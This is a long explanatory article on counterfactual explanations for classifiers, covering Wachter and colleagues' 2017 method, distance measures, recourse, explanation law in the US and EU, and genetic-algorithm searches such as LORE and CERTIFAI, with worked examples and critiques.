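# Counterfactual Explanations for Classifiers: Genetic Search for Minimal Changes and Its Use in Fairness Audits

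## Explaining a rejection by the smallest change that would reverse it, to 2019

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have to differ for a computer program to reach another decision about them. Researchers in law and machine learning proposed it in 2017 to explain automated decisions, such as refusals of credit, without describing how the program works internally. Producing an explanation requires searching the possible changes to the data for a small one that reverses the decision. Since 2019, researchers have run this search with genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate answers over many rounds, and have compared the size of the changes between groups, such as women and men, to judge whether a program is fair to them.

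An applicant who earns £30,000 a year asks a bank for a loan. The bank passes the application to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, here approval and rejection. The classifier's inputs, such as income, debts and whether the applicant rents or owns a home, are called features. Most such classifiers first compute a score, for instance an estimated chance of repayment, and the bank approves everyone whose score is above a decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and this applicant scores 0.43, the bank rejects the application.

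The applicant will not see the classifier's code or its weights, the numbers set by training, and an outside auditor may not see them either. But an auditor can sometimes get black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. Each evaluation of an input is called a query. After enough queries, the auditor might find that the same application is approved with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The altered application is a counterfactual, and the change in income is the explanation.

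### The proposal of 2017

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the idea the form it still has. Its main example is the applicant above, who was refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000 and was told, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." Such a statement gives the actual values of certain features, then the values that would have produced the desired score with everything else unchanged. A few years earlier, David Martens and Foster Provost had used a similar method on web pages, removing words until a classifier stopped labelling a page as adult content. Their procedure could only delete words and did not extend to quantities such as income.

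Wachter and colleagues wanted the statement to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. An applicant who really earns £48,000 learns that the bank holds a wrong figure and can object. One who does earn £30,000 has a target, but it is valid only while the bank keeps the same classifier. The statement helps least with understanding, because it covers only one of the many things the decision depends on and does not show how the debts affected it. The single change it describes may also involve a fact that is correct and that the applicant cannot alter, so Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals.

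A counterfactual explanation is narrow, but it can be given without describing the classifier. A modern neural network can have millions of weights, and a list of them would be useless to a layperson, who can understand a counterfactual without technical knowledge. Firms also have reasons to keep their models secret, and a counterfactual reveals little about the model.

To find the counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues turned the training of a classifier around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data:

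$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x_i,x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's actual data, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f_w$ the classifier with weights $w$, and $y'$ the score the person would like to have. The squared term measures how far the candidate's score is from that target, and $d$ measures how far the candidate is from the person's actual data. $\lambda$ sets how much missing the target counts relative to distance. The search solves for $x'$ with a modest $\lambda$, then repeatedly raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck at a local optimum, they started it from several random points and kept the best result. The runners-up can serve as alternative explanations.

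Everything then hangs on $d$. A change of 1,000 means little in pounds of income and is impossible in years of age, so each feature needs its own yardstick. Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of people in the data from the middle person:

$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k=\operatorname{median}_j\big|X_{j,k}-\operatorname{median}_l X_{l,k}\big|$$

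The index $k$ runs over the features, and $X_{j,k}$ is the value of feature $k$ for person $j$ in the data. Suppose the bank's data hold five people with incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £110,000. The median is £30,000, the deviations from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £80,000, and the median of those deviations is £10,000. A raise from £30,000 to £45,000 therefore has a distance of £15,000 divided by £10,000, or 1.5. The standard deviation, which is more commonly used, would be about £33,000 here, almost entirely because of the one high earner.

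The formula adds up absolute changes rather than squared ones, which makes the explanations easier to read. Under squared distance, one change of size 2 adds 4 to the total while two changes of size 1 add only 2, so the search favors small changes to many features. Under absolute distance, both options add 2, and the search tends to put the whole change on the feature that moves the score most per unit of distance.

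Wachter and colleagues used law-school records to show how the choice of distance affects the counterfactuals. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the entrance test, the LSAT. For each of five students, they searched for the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction. Race was coded 0 for white and 1 for black, but plain squared distance gave values of 0.9 for one student and −0.4 for another. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 led instead to impossible grade-point averages, 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With MAD-scaled distance, the grade-point averages did not change and the results were easier to understand. One black student with an LSAT score of 28 would have had an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. The search also changed the race of the other black student.

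Nobody can act on such advice, but with distances of this type, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the classifier's treatment of that person depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the classifier ignored it. The explanations for the three white students left race unchanged, although the same network scored them.

### Causal counterfactuals and counterfactual fairness

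The word "counterfactual" already had a stricter meaning in the study of causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses it for a claim about what would have happened in the world had something been different. Working that out requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. If the applicant had held a better-paid job, their debts would probably have been different too, and a causal model has to include that effect. Wachter and colleagues change the income and hold everything else fixed. Their counterfactual describes the classifier's output, so it stays true even if nobody could raise their income without something else changing too.

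Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell deliberately left causation out of their method. Treating features as independent is reasonable when checking a file for mistakes, since a typing error in one box does not alter the others. They also thought it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of features such as number of pregnancies, age and body mass, and even harder to explain it to a layperson. The first reason is strong for contesting a decision but weaker for advice on what to do, a point that critics of the method made from 2020 under the name of causal recourse.

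Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used Pearl's kind of counterfactual for a different purpose. (Chris Russell is an author of both papers, which may have added to the confusion.) They call a predictor counterfactually fair if its output for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

$$P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)=P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)$$

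$\hat Y$ is the prediction, $A$ the protected attribute (a trait such as race or sex), $X$ the other features, and $U$ the unobserved background factors. The subscript $A\leftarrow a'$ means setting the attribute to $a'$ in the causal model. To compute the result, one infers the person's probable background factors from their data, switches the attribute, and recalculates everything it affects.

Their car insurance example shows why downstream effects matter. Suppose aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, and members of one race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars does not use race directly. Changing only a driver's race, as in a counterfactual explanation, would not change the premium. In the causal model, however, changing race also changes the likely colour of the car, and with it the premium, so the pricing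 is unfair by this definition. Kusner and colleagues change the group and require the decision to stay the same, whereas Wachter and colleagues look for a change that alters the decision.

Most work on fair classifiers compares outcomes across groups. Demographic parity holds when the classifier approves the same share of each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity, which holds when the classifier approves the same share of those in each group who would repay. Hardt and colleagues preferred this criterion because a bank can achieve demographic parity by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. Both criteria measure predictive fairness, meaning equality in the classifier's decisions or error rates, and ignore how far rejected applicants are from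 approval. Two groups can have the same rejection rate even if the rejected members of one are just below the threshold and those of the other are far below it.

Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistics, rather than explanations of single decisions, to be the best tools for finding systematic bias, and they did not offer their explanations as a remedy for it. A later measure, burden, turned the explanations into such a statistic by averaging their distances from the original cases over a whole group.

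### The law on explanations

In the United States, the demand for explanations comes from consumer law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice giving the principal reasons. An applicant refused for insufficient income still doesn't know how much would have been enough. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) proposed that the notice include exact changes that would lead to approval, such as cutting debt from $3,250 to $1,000. Lenders must still send these notices as of December 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) revised parts of Regulation B, which implements the Act, with effect from 21 July 2026, but the abstract of its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programmes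 as its subjects, and does not list the notices. The revision is still a large change for anyone who compares groups, because it removes the "effects test", which had been in the regulation since 1977. Under that test, a lending practice that looks neutral could be unlawful because it falls harder on one group. NCLC, a consumer-law centre, objected to the removal.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to significant, fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that this did not amount to a binding right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, recognised such a right. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the assessor had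 told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. Under the ruling, the assessor must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation can therefore help a company meet its duty, but it is not compulsory and does not replace a description of how the company used the data. These provisions remain in force in December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, the GDPR's safeguard against automated decisions, in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi's *The Digital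 Omnibus*, a commentary by a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the member states that dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but had yet to negotiate with the Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Neither regime specifies which of the many possible counterfactuals a person should get. Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by five properties, and the law-school results illustrate most of them.

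Validity means that the classifier gives the counterfactual the desired outcome. A search that balances reaching the target against staying close to the original data can stop slightly short of the target. When Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would bring patients to a diabetes risk of 0.5, their examples ended at 0.51. The gap is harmless in an illustration, but it would make the counterfactuals invalid if 0.5 were the cut-off. Proximity means that the counterfactual is close to the person's data, and sparsity means that few features change. Plausibility means that the counterfactual resembles data that really occur, which rules out a grade-point average of 8.4. Actionability means that the person could make the changes, so a search for actionable counterfactuals holds features such as age and race fixed.

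Work on image recognition suggests that the smallest change that reverses a decision may be implausible. Researchers in that field had long been computing tiny alterations that make a classifier mislabel a picture, and Wachter and colleagues point out that this is the same search as the one for counterfactuals. The altered pictures look unchanged to people. The alterations seem to work because they push the pictures slightly outside the range of real images, where the classifier has never had to perform. A counterfactual very close to the original application can likewise reflect an accident of the model rather than what the bank rewards.

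The properties also conflict. The nearest counterfactual may change six features slightly, while the sparsest changes one feature a lot. The value of actionability also depends on who is using the explanation. A rule against changing race would improve the advice to the two black students, but it would also remove the only line in their explanations that shows the network uses race.

Measuring proximity with the median absolute deviation (MAD) fails for features that are not quantities. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, points out that the MAD of a yes-or-no feature is zero, because the median is the more common answer and most people do not deviate from it, so the formula divides by zero. He substituted a rescaled standard deviation for such features. Another common choice is Gower distance, which the statistician John Gower introduced in 1971 for data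 that mix numbers and categories. For a number, it divides the change by the feature's range in the data. For a category, it counts 0 if the value is the same and 1 if it differs. It then averages these over all features.

Give the loan applicant two features, income and housing, and use the five incomes from before, whose range is £90,000. One counterfactual raises income from £30,000 to £45,000 and leaves the applicant renting. Its Gower distance is

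$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{15{,}000}{90{,}000}+0\right)\approx 0.08$$

Another raises income only to £33,000 but turns the renter into a home owner:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3{,}000}{90{,}000}+1\right)\approx 0.52$$

The raise is by far the smaller change because the formula treats any switch of category as equal to a move across the entire range of incomes, from the poorest person in the data to the richest. This is a convention, and nobody has measured what it takes to buy a house. A single extreme income can also change the range greatly. If the top earner made £1,010,000 instead of £110,000, the first distance would fall from 0.08 to under 0.01, while the MAD of income would stay at £10,000. Any comparison of distances between groups depends on such choices.

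### The first searches

Wachter and colleagues searched by gradient descent, which repeatedly works out the direction in which a small change to each feature would improve the result and takes a step that way. Their paper's title describes the explanations as made without opening the black box. This is true for the person who receives an explanation, who sees nothing of the model's inside, but the search needs the gradient, and computing that normally takes the weights. The model's score must also vary smoothly. A decision tree, which sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, gives the same output over wide stretches of data and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to step. Categories cause trouble even in smooth models, as the fractional races showed. Running the search once for each value of race was workable with a single feature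 of two values, but ten such features would need 1,024 runs.

Russell, who had helped write the loss, later added a numerical objection. Ensuring validity requires a large $\lambda$, and the objective then forms a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary, a shape known to be hard to optimise. The best solutions also lie at kinks, where the gradient jumps.

He and Ustun and colleagues independently turned to integer programming instead. An integer programme is an optimisation problem in which some variables may take only whole-number values, and when all its formulas are linear, standard software can find the best solution and prove that no better one exists. Ustun and colleagues wrote the problem as

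$$\min\; \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\;\; a\in A(x)$$

where $a$ is an action, meaning a set of changes to the person's features $x$, and $A(x)$ contains only the actions open to that person. Age stays out of it. Education can rise but not fall, and the number of credit cards can go from five to three but not to half a card. They called a person's ability to obtain approval in this way recourse. In their experiments the software took less than a tenth of a second per person, and it returned either the cheapest action or a proof that none exists. The proof is the most valuable part for an audit. When a gradient search comes back with nothing, recourse may still exist and the search may have missed it.

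For audits, they measured the cost of an action in percentiles, using the feature that has to move furthest through the population. A cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. On the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained a series of models that differed only in how strongly training discouraged the use of many features. Accuracy hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39, and under the stricter settings some people had no recourse. They traced this to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, which people who had defaulted could not change. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults would give those people recourse.

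In another experiment, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data to imitate the thin credit histories of young adults. The median cost of recourse for young adults was then 0.66, against 0.14 under a model trained on everyone, although both models approved the same share of applicants overall. They also trained a model on German loan records without using sex as an input, and found that the cost of recourse could still differ between men and women who had the same outcome and a similar predicted risk. These experiments compare recourse fairness, which is equality between groups in how hard it is to reverse a rejection, and show that a gap can open even when the model doesn't use the protected attribute.

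Russell's programme dealt with messier data, such as a set of credit records from the scoring company FICO. In these records, the feature for months since the last missed payment holds either a number of months or a code such as −7, −8 or −9 for a situation like "no record". The difference between −7 and −8 is therefore not a month. Statisticians split such a feature into one column for the number and a yes-or-no column for each code, but a search over those columns can switch on several codes at once, which is impossible for a real applicant. Russell wrote a small set of linear constraints that rule out such combinations, so that every solution translates back into a valid record. To get several different explanations for one person, his method forbids the changes it has already proposed and solves again.

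All of this works only for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, and the solver has to know the weights. For more complicated models, Ustun and colleagues suggested using a linear approximation around each person. They wrote that this may find usable actions but can no longer prove that no action exists.

A third approach searches existing data instead of optimising. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google program that takes a rejected case and finds the most similar real case with the other outcome in the loaded data. It works with any type of model and needs only black-box access. To measure how far apart two cases are, it divides each numerical difference by the feature's standard deviation. When two cases differ in a category, it uses the probability that two random people in the data would share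 a value for that feature. If 90 per cent of people rent and the rest own, the difference between renting and owning counts as 0.82, and if half rent, it counts as 0.5.

A real case is always plausible, but it may be neither near nor useful. In their main example, Wexler and colleagues loaded 500 people from US census data and a neural network that predicts high or low income. For one person with a capital gain of $3,411 and a prediction of low income, the nearest person with the opposite prediction was slightly younger, worked more hours and had no capital gain. Yet manually raising the first person's capital gain to $20,000, with nothing else changed, lifted the score from 0.336 to 0.991. The look-up could have returned that edited record only if someone in the data already matched it. It also gave a poor picture of the model, which gave high scores to people with large gains, and sometimes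 to those with none, but lower scores to those with small gains. Where a region of the data has few approved cases, everyone rejected there gets a distant match, even if the decision boundary is close.

By 2019, a lender with a linear model could compute the smallest change exactly, and the owner of a neural network could try gradients. An auditor who had only black-box access to a model, and whose data mixed numbers and categories, could only search existing records for an answer. Genetic algorithms need neither gradients nor linearity, and they can create records that are not in the data. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Michael Lash and colleagues had already tried them as one of five methods for what they called inverse classification.

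## A genetic algorithm that works on any classifier, 2019

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a fitness score. In every round, or generation, it keeps the fitter candidates and uses them to make new ones in two ways. Mutation changes some of a candidate's values at random. Crossover exchanges values between two candidates, so one of the offspring may inherit the best part of each. The computer scientist John Holland worked out the theory in the 1970s, and engineers have since used such algorithms on problems where it is easy to test a proposed solution but hard to calculate the best one.

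A genetic algorithm suits the search for a counterfactual because each candidate is an altered application that can be tested with one query and one distance calculation. The algorithm needs no gradient, so the flat stretches of a decision tree do not stop it. It also handles categories, since mutation replaces "renting" with "owning" and crossover copies whole values from one candidate to another, so no candidate ends up with a race of 0.9. The search ends with a population of candidates, so it can return several explanations. In *GeCo*, Schleich and Zhang (2021) built their system on a genetic algorithm for much the same reasons, and because it is easy to combine with rules about which changes are allowed.

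### Two earlier uses

Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Inverse Classification*, used a genetic algorithm to look for ways to lower a patient's risk of heart disease. They separated the features a patient cannot change, such as age, from those the patient can change directly and those that change as a result, as blood glucose might after a change of diet. A second model predicted the indirect effects. The algorithm searched for the lowest risk it could reach while keeping the total cost of the direct changes within a fixed budget. When crossover or mutation produced a candidate that exceeded the budget or left the permitted range, the algorithm moved it to the nearest permitted point. For one patient, the recommended changes lowered the risk predicted by a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, from 55 per cent to below 30 per cent. A counterfactual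 search instead fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it.

LORE, short for "local rule-based explanations", gave the genetic algorithm a more indirect job. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, used it to produce training data for a second, simpler classifier. The algorithm starts with identical copies of the person's record and varies them for ten generations. One run breeds similar records that get the same decision as the person, and another breeds similar records that get the opposite decision. The fitness in the second run is

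$$\text{fitness}(z)=I_{b(x)\neq b(z)}+\big(1-d(x,z)\big)-I_{x=z}$$

where $x$ is the person, $z$ a candidate, $b$ the classifier, and $d$ a distance between 0 and 1. Each $I$ equals 1 if the condition in its subscript holds and 0 if not. An unchanged copy scores 0. A record at distance 0.2 scores 0.8 if the decision stays the same and 1.8 if it is reversed.

The two runs together give 1,000 records by default. LORE trains a decision tree on these records, labelled with the hidden classifier's decisions, and reads the explanation off the tree. In one example, the tree predicts that a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 will be refused a loan, because it predicts refusal for all clerks aged 25 or under who earn 900 or less. Four branches of the tree lead to approval, and LORE keeps the two whose conditions the clerk comes closest to meeting. One requires only that the clerk earn more than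 900, and the other requires only a different job. Each of these rules covers a range of applications, whereas a counterfactual is a single record.

However, the rules describe the tree, which only imitates the classifier. Guidotti and colleagues tested how closely the two matched, using three datasets and three types of classifier. The tree and the classifier agreed on 96 per cent of the people whose decisions were being explained, but on only 59 per cent of the counterfactual records built from the rules, so roughly four in ten of the recommended changes would not have worked. Training the tree on the 100 most similar existing records instead lowered the second figure to 35 per cent.

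### CERTIFAI's search

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, did without the tree. They objected that a local imitation can be inaccurate and that the rule with the fewest unmet conditions need not describe the smallest change. Their genetic algorithm works on the counterfactual itself, and solves

$$\min_{c}\; d(x,c)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(c)\neq f(x)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the person's data and $c$ the counterfactual. The search runs as follows.

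1. Generate random records within the permitted values, and keep only those that get the desired decision. These form the starting population.
2. Give each candidate a fitness of $1/d(x,c)$, so that nearer candidates score higher, and select the fittest.
3. Mutate some of them by changing a few feature values arbitrarily.
4. Cross some of them over by exchanging randomly chosen feature values between candidates.
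5. Query the classifier on the new candidates, drop any that it doesn't approve, and score the rest. Go back to selection, or stop if the set number of generations is over and return the fittest candidate.

Every member of the population is therefore a valid counterfactual, so the search can stop after any generation. CERTIFAI also needs only the classifier's decision, which may be all that a bank reveals, while the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues needs a score. But because it uses only the decision, CERTIFAI discards candidates just short of the threshold along with those far from it, whereas LORE's fitness function lets a close but still rejected record survive and vary further.

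Sharma and colleagues set the probability of mutation to 0.2 and of crossover to 0.5, values they call standard and which LORE also uses. They chose the number of generations by trying several values. Their rule for population size is the square of the number of features, up to a maximum of 30,000. Without that cap, a 784-pixel image with every pixel a feature would need over 600,000 candidates. Their own experiments on tables of personal data did not follow the rule. They used 500 candidates for the dataset with eight features, where the rule gives 64, and 1,000 for the one with 14 features, where it gives 196. These searches ran for 300 and 500 generations respectively. Anyone who applies the rule to similar data will therefore run a much smaller search.

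### A search worked through by hand

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 25, counting both in thousands of pounds. An applicant earns 30 and owes 10. The difference is 20, so the lender rejects them. The search doesn't know the rule and can only submit applications. Let the distance be

$$d=\frac{|\text{change in income}|}{100}+\frac{|\text{change in debt}|}{50}$$

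and let the starting population consist of three approved records.

| Income, debt | Origin | Income minus debt | Approved? | Distance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20 | random start | 40 | yes | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 45, 10 | random start | 35 | yes | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 38, 4 | random start | 34 | yes | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 38, 10 | crossover | 28 | yes | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| 33, 10 | mutation | 23 | no | 0.03 | dropped |
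| 35, 10 | mutation | 25 | yes | 0.05 | 20.0 |

Selection removes (60, 20), the least fit. Crossing the other two combines the income of one with the debt of the other, and the result, (38, 10), is nearer to the applicant than either parent. The same crossing produces (45, 4), at a distance of 0.27, which selection will soon remove. Mutation then tries other incomes for (38, 10). An income of 33 would be nearer still, but the lender rejects it, so that candidate is dropped. An income of 35 is just enough for approval.

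The nearest approved record is (35, 10). The applicant's income minus debt must rise by 5. Each unit adds 0.01 to the distance if it comes from raising income and 0.02 if it comes from lowering debt, so the smallest change is to raise income by 5. Someone who knows the lender's rule can verify this, but the algorithm has no access to the rule, so it continues until its generations run out. If they had run out one step earlier, it would have returned an income increase of 8 when 5 was enough. The search error, which is the distance found minus the smallest possible distance, would have been 0.03.

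Improvements also get rarer towards the end of the search. If mutation picks a new income from the whole numbers between 0 and 100, only three of the 101 values, 35, 36 and 37, improve on (38, 10). A large population makes up for this by trying many mutations at once.

It may not be enough if the candidates are all alike. The whole population might consist of copies of (30, 5), an application with the same income and less debt. The lender approves it, and its distance is 0.10, twice the minimum. No change to a single feature improves on it, because a lower income or a higher debt would lose the approval, and a higher income or a lower debt would increase the distance. The search can escape only if one mutation alters both features in the right way, or if a worse candidate survives long enough to be improved.

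### Ranges, frozen features and the diabetes examples

Users of CERTIFAI can limit the search in advance by giving each feature a set of permitted values, which is an interval for a number or a list for a category. If an applicant cannot raise their income from $10,000 to $900,000, the interval might run from $10,000 to $15,000. The user can freeze a feature such as race by permitting only its current value. The algorithm draws random values only from these sets, so it never has to check afterwards whether a change was allowed. But because each set covers a single feature, they can't account for links between features, such as the fact that an applicant who earned a new degree would also be several years older.

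If no counterfactual lies within the limits, the program returns no solution and prompts the user to widen the ranges, according to the February 2020 conference version of Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh's *CERTIFAI*. Unlike the proofs of Ustun and colleagues, an empty result from CERTIFAI does not prove that the person has no recourse, because the random draws may have missed a small region of approved records.

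To show why limits on feature values matter, Sharma and colleagues trained a neural network to predict diabetes using Pima, a widely used dataset with eight features for each of 768 women in Arizona. They then explained two predictions of high risk, with and without the limits.

| Person | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | glucose from 115 to 71 | body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1 |
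| 2 | glucose from 168 to 89 | age from 34 to 44 |

Nobody can live healthily with a body mass index of 10.1, and the second woman can't decide to be ten years older. It is also odd that ageing should lower the predicted risk, since diabetes becomes more common with age. Such a counterfactual probably reflects a quirk of the network. (The explanation in words for the first woman is "Had your glucose been less by 34", but the drop from 115 to 71 is 44.)

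Sharma and colleagues explain the first woman's result by noting that the change in body mass index (25.2) is smaller than the change in glucose (44), but these raw numbers are on very different scales. *A diabetes prediction model based on Boruta feature selection and ensemble learning* gives recorded values from 0 to 67.1 for body mass index and from 0 to 199 for glucose. As a share of these ranges, body mass index fell by 0.38 and glucose by only 0.22. The search without limits could also have proposed the lower glucose, which was the smaller change on this scale. So either the search compared raw units, which Sharma and colleagues advise against elsewhere in their paper, or it missed a better answer.

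Someone who knows the subject has to set the limits for each feature, or at least clean the data first. For the census data discussed below, the 2020 paper took the permitted hours of work from the minimum and maximum in the dataset. Doing this with body mass index would set the lower limit at 0 and so permit a value of 10.1. *An enhanced diabetes prediction amidst COVID-19 using ensemble models* counts 11 zeros for body mass index and 5 for glucose, and treats them all as missing data.

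### Two explanations for one person

The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With it, Sharma and colleagues demonstrated that one run can return several explanations. They froze features such as native country, let the search finish, and took the two fittest candidates that changed different features. One person, predicted to earn less than $50,000, got these alternatives:

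- a bachelor's degree instead of schooling up to 12th grade, and an executive or managerial job instead of one in technical support;
- a working week of 70 hours instead of 50, and a private employer instead of local government.

Russell's method would have needed a second run to produce both explanations. Having both gives the person a choice, though neither is easy, since the degree takes years and the person already works 50 hours a week. The first alternative also has a technical flaw, because the Adult data record education as both a category and a number, and the explanation lists a change only in the category. If the number stayed at its old value, the counterfactual describes a graduate with a 12th-grader's level of education. Separate ranges for each feature cannot prevent this mismatch.

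The reported accuracy of the network behind these explanations raises a more serious doubt. Sharma and colleagues report that it classified 99.2 per cent of the test records correctly. The University of Toronto's notes on the data, *The Adult dataset*, list error rates between 14 and 21 per cent for 16 standard algorithms. They also put 76 per cent of the people in the lower income group, so a program that always guessed "lower" would be right 76 per cent of the time. Accuracy has hardly improved since. In *CONFEX* (2025), a paper on another way of computing counterfactuals, neural networks and random forests reached about 85 per cent. An ordinary network with four hidden layers would therefore have an error rate of 0.8 per cent, less than a tenth of the usual one.

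The 99.6 per cent accuracy on the diabetes data is just as surprising. The paper's decision tree was 73 per cent accurate, and its support vector machine, another common type of classifier, was 81 per cent accurate. The test set was a fifth of the 768 records, or about 154 people. One mistake among 154 gives 99.4 per cent and no mistakes give 100, so a single test could not have produced 99.6. Three mistakes among all 768 records would give 99.6, which would be consistent with a test that included the training data, though an average over several runs could also give that figure. Sharma and colleagues do not explain either result, and the main text of the 2020 version leaves out the 99.2 per cent.

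The counterfactuals are still valid, because validity depends only on the network's decisions, not on its accuracy. But if the network had memorised its training data, or if the answer had leaked into its inputs, its decision boundary would differ from that of a normal income classifier. The examples show that the search runs on a neural network with mixed data, but they are poor evidence of what its explanations look like for a model that a bank might use. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of racial groups on this dataset has the same weakness.

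### Two definitions of distance

The 2019 and 2020 papers also disagree about what the search minimises. Both add up the changes in numerical features, scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD) where training data are available, and use simple matching (same or different) for categories. In 2019, Sharma and colleagues weighted the two parts by the number of features of each type:

$$d(x,c)=\frac{n_{\text{con}}}{n}\,\text{NormAbs}(x,c)+\frac{n_{\text{cat}}}{n}\,\text{SimpMat}(x,c)$$

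Here $n_{\text{con}}$ is the number of numerical features, $n_{\text{cat}}$ the number of categories, and $n$ their total. The 2020 version drops the weights:

$$d(x,c)=\text{NormAbs}(x,c)+\text{SimpMat}(x,c)$$

For the diabetes data, where every feature is a number, the formulas give the same distance. The Adult data have six numerical features and eight categorical ones, so the choice of formula can change the explanation. Suppose one counterfactual raises a person's working hours by 1.2 times the MAD, another changes only their type of employer, and each category that differs counts as 1. Without weights, the distances are 1.2 and 1, so the new employer is the smaller change. With weights, they are 1.2 × 6/14, or 0.51, and 1 × 8/14, or 0.57, so the longer hours are the smaller change. The 2020 paper does not comment on the change of formula, and its two explanations for the person in the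 Adult data are the same as in 2019.

Neither formula handles a MAD of zero, the problem Russell had found with yes-or-no features. The same problem affects capital gains in the Adult data, because most people have none. Anyone who reimplements CERTIFAI has to pick a formula and a substitute for the MAD when it is zero, so two faithful versions may give the same person different recommendations.

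### How near the answers are

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the search may not find the nearest counterfactual. They argue that no practical method could guarantee this for an arbitrary classifier with many features, and that alternatives such as Google's What-If Tool give up more. This is a fair defence when the auditor has only black-box access, but it doesn't apply when the auditor has the weights of a linear model and can use integer programming.

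The search can miss a much smaller change, as an experiment in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints* (Ruiz-Torrubiano, 2024) shows. Ruiz-Torrubiano took a public implementation of CERTIFAI and limited the number of features it may change. One dataset rates cars by six categorical features, so the distance depends only on how many features differ. For one car, the original search changed the price, the maintenance cost, the number of passengers and the safety level. With a limit of two features, the search found that more passengers and a bigger luggage boot were enough to change the rating. The original search could have returned that answer too, but it returned one twice as far away, and nothing in the output showed that a closer one existed. It ran for only ten generations, against the hundreds that Sharma and colleagues used, so a longer run might have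 done better.

CERTIFAI has to find approved records at random before it can improve them. If a classifier approves one random record in a thousand, filling a starting population of 1,000 takes about a million queries. Schleich and Zhang thought it was unclear how to compute this population, and when they reimplemented the method, they started from approved people in the data instead.

Starting from random records also makes sparse counterfactuals harder to find. A random record differs from the applicant in almost every feature, and the search must return each feature that needn't change to its exact original value. Crossover can spread that value through the population but cannot create it. In the worked example, the candidate (45, 10) happened to have the applicant's debt. Without it, the only debts in the population would have been 20 and 4, and a mutation would have had to produce 10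 by chance. LORE avoids this problem by starting from copies of the person's record.

The fitness function does little to limit the number of changed features, since it measures distance and gives no separate reward for leaving a feature alone. A small leftover difference in age or working hours has almost no effect on the fitness. In Schleich and Zhang's version, the counterfactuals for a set of credit-card customers changed an average of 3.15 features out of 14. Ruiz-Torrubiano got an average of 3.1 out of five on a dataset that matches patients to drugs. For a 16-year-old with low blood pressure, high cholesterol and a sodium-to-potassium ratio of 12.0, the search changed every feature except sex, including age, which went from 16 to 17.

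His remedy was a penalty so large that a candidate with too many changes could never win. With a limit of two changes, the same patient's counterfactual kept the original blood pressure and cholesterol but raised the ratio to 22.8 and lowered the age by a year, to 15. This explanation is shorter, but it requires a much larger change in the blood. Because it also requires the patient to become younger, limiting the number of changes does not remove the need to freeze features such as age.

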